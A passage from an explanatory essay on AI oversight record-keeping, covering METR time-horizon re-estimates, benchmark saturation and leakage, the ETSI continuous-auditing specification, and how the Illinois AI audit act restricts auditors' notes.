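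Suppose an overseer measured o3's time horizon at 94 minutes in the old harness, and a year later measured an updated version at 85 minutes in the new harness. o3 would have scored 78 minutes in the new harness, so the update raised the time horizon by 9%. An overseer who compared only the two recorded results would see a drop of about 10% and might relax. To correct the comparison, the overseer has to run the old model in the new harness or the new model in the old one. If the developer has retired the old model and the old harness no longer works, nobody can make the correction.

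METR changed its tasks at the same time, adding 73, removing 15 and editing 53. With the combined changes, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these differences to the new tasks and to chance. Its estimate of the doubling time for the leading models' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

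METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* presents the old and new series separately and links to the raw data and the code that analyses them. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Because it had kept the results, METR could recalculate the estimates without testing any model again.

### How tests wear out

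A test becomes saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer show which of two strong models is better, or by how much. METR's tests are nearly saturated. They include about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that results for the strongest models increasingly depend on how analysts process them. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

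Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. As a check, METR changed those failures to successes in the data, which had the strange effect of lowering the model's estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9. METR's method fits a curve to success rates at different task lengths, and the failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. This raised the estimate for very long tasks, where there was little data to constrain it.

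The usual remedy for a saturated benchmark is to replace the easy tasks. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, omits saturated tasks, includes repaired versions of others and has new limits on time and computing power. The new scores should be more informative, but they are not directly comparable with the old ones. An overseer can avoid a break in its series of scores by running both versions on the same few models before dropping the old one.

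Test questions or answers can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then recall a solution instead of working it out. Published tests are the most likely to leak. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to just over 7.

METR doubts that leakage explains the difference, although it looks like leakage. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 was good at similar problems elsewhere. METR's explanation is plausible, though it depends partly on Anthropic's word. METR could at least check for leakage because it had kept most of its tasks private. A new NIST programme also tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation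 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Secrecy makes a test last longer, but a private test may disappear with the body that holds it unless another organisation has a copy.

### Automated audits under the ETSI specification

If records and tools can hold enough of an overseer's knowledge, software might do much of the auditing. In January, ETSI (2026), one of three official European standards organisations, announced TS 104 008, a specification for this kind of auditing.

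ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out the method and illustrates it with an AI assistant that summarises customer support requests. The risk is that the assistant will copy names or phone numbers into its summaries or logs.

1. The organisation collects the requirements that apply, in this case from EU data protection law and the AI Act, and turns them into a single goal of keeping readable personal data out of outputs and logs.
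2. It translates the goal into something software can measure, such as the share of summaries that contain an email address, and sets a limit.
3. Software gathers evidence, compares it with the limit and updates the system's status. It does so whenever the developer deploys a new model, at set intervals, and after warning signs such as a drop in performance.
4. If the system fails, the developer makes a correction, and the next cycle shows whether it worked.

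The specification would preserve records that one-off assessments tend to lose. The organisation has to store every measurement and report in searchable form and link each one to the rules in force at the time. Earlier results inform the design of later assessments. A newcomer could therefore see when a system started failing a check and why the limit was set where it was.

People still have to make the most important decisions. They choose the requirements, measurements and limits, and must justify each limit by how the system will be used. A named person has the authority to accept a risk. Interested parties approve the whole design before the software starts, and again after any "significant" change to the system, its data or the requirements. Someone has to judge which changes are significant, which is the long-standing problem of deciding what counts as a material change.

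Someone also has to check the monitoring software. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that continuous auditing still depends on a one-off audit. An independent professional can examine the AI system less often but must first examine the software that monitors it. Brown runs a company that sells independent AI audits and so stands to gain from this conclusion, but the argument is sound. For example, a monitor that checks only for email addresses can report a perfect record for years while the AI assistant it monitors leaks phone numbers.

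While the specification was still a draft, Knoblauch, one of the method's developers, acknowledged similar limits in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*: the process was not fully automated, translating requirements into measurements could be subjective, and some aspects of quality could not be measured at all. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a trial on a system that answers questions about medical images. The trial was a proof of concept that applied only part of the relevant guidelines, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a leading general-purpose model.

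The specification also gives the company under audit much of the control. The developer normally leads the design of the measurements, runs the software and holds the results. An outside auditor has to verify or accept the design, but a developer may also choose to assess itself. ETSI requires a stated period for keeping evidence but does not set its length. An overseer that wants its own record of the system would need to take copies of the evidence.

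### What Illinois lets an auditor keep

The Illinois General Assembly's act on AI audits may make it hard for auditors to take copies. A developer must give its auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may restrict how the auditor takes notes, makes copies, and keeps or removes material. It may also require the auditor to do all the reading at the company's premises.

The act requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". "A frontier model" could mean the models that the audit covered or any advanced model the company offers, in which case the five years may not begin for decades. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask to see the report are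 still entitled only to a redacted version.

| Record | Who is sure to have it |
|---|---|
| Redacted report | The developer, the state and the public |
| Unredacted report | The developer |
| The auditor's notes and copies of evidence | Possibly nobody |

A new auditor would have better access to past records than the state. The act entitles auditors to unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under it, which seems to include earlier audit reports. An audit report must describe the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor examined and any material departures from the act, but it need not include the evidence itself.

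Suppose an auditor reads 40 internal incident records on a company computer and finds that staff handled 38 properly. The auditor decides that the other two are not serious enough to mention and leaves without notes. Two years later, a different auditor finds a similar lapse. The new auditor can't tell whether it is an isolated mistake or the third of its kind without finding the earlier cases again, and has to rely on the developer to have kept them. Having the new auditor shadow the first would help only if the confidentiality agreement let them discuss the records.

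US financial auditors, by contrast, must keep their working papers for seven years. The Illinois act requires AI audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so an auditor could argue that a ban on all notes would make a proper audit impossible. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because the act expressly allows the restrictions.

The rules also make an existing auditor harder to replace. If the details of past audits exist only in the auditor's memory and the developer's files, a new firm starts at a large disadvantage. The developer and the auditor each have a good reason not to change, and with no limit on tenure they could stay together indefinitely.

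The lost information could have stayed useful for a long time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that findings about a company's governance go out of date slowest. Illinois audits mainly concern whether a company follows its own safety plan, so notes from 2028 might still help an auditor in 2031.

The restrictions exist for serious security reasons. The act lists trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. An auditor's notes might describe a jailbreak that the developer has not yet fixed, or weaknesses in the protection of a model's weights. A small audit firm with several leading developers as clients would be an attractive target for spies, and probably an easier one than the developers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that better access to technical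 information improves an audit but also increases the security risk. They suggest giving auditors different levels of access, setting time limits, or having them work in a "clean room", a controlled environment for examining sensitive material.

A sealed archive could protect secrets without destroying the auditor's working papers. The auditor would write full notes in the clean room and leave them there, encrypted, for the next auditor to open. To guard against tampering, the auditor could take away a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. The hash reveals nothing useful about the notes, but the next auditor could use it to confirm that they are unaltered. The developer could still lose the archive, so someone else, perhaps the state, would have to hold a second encrypted copy. The Illinois act doesn't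 require any of this, so an auditor who wanted such an archive would have to negotiate it with the company under audit.
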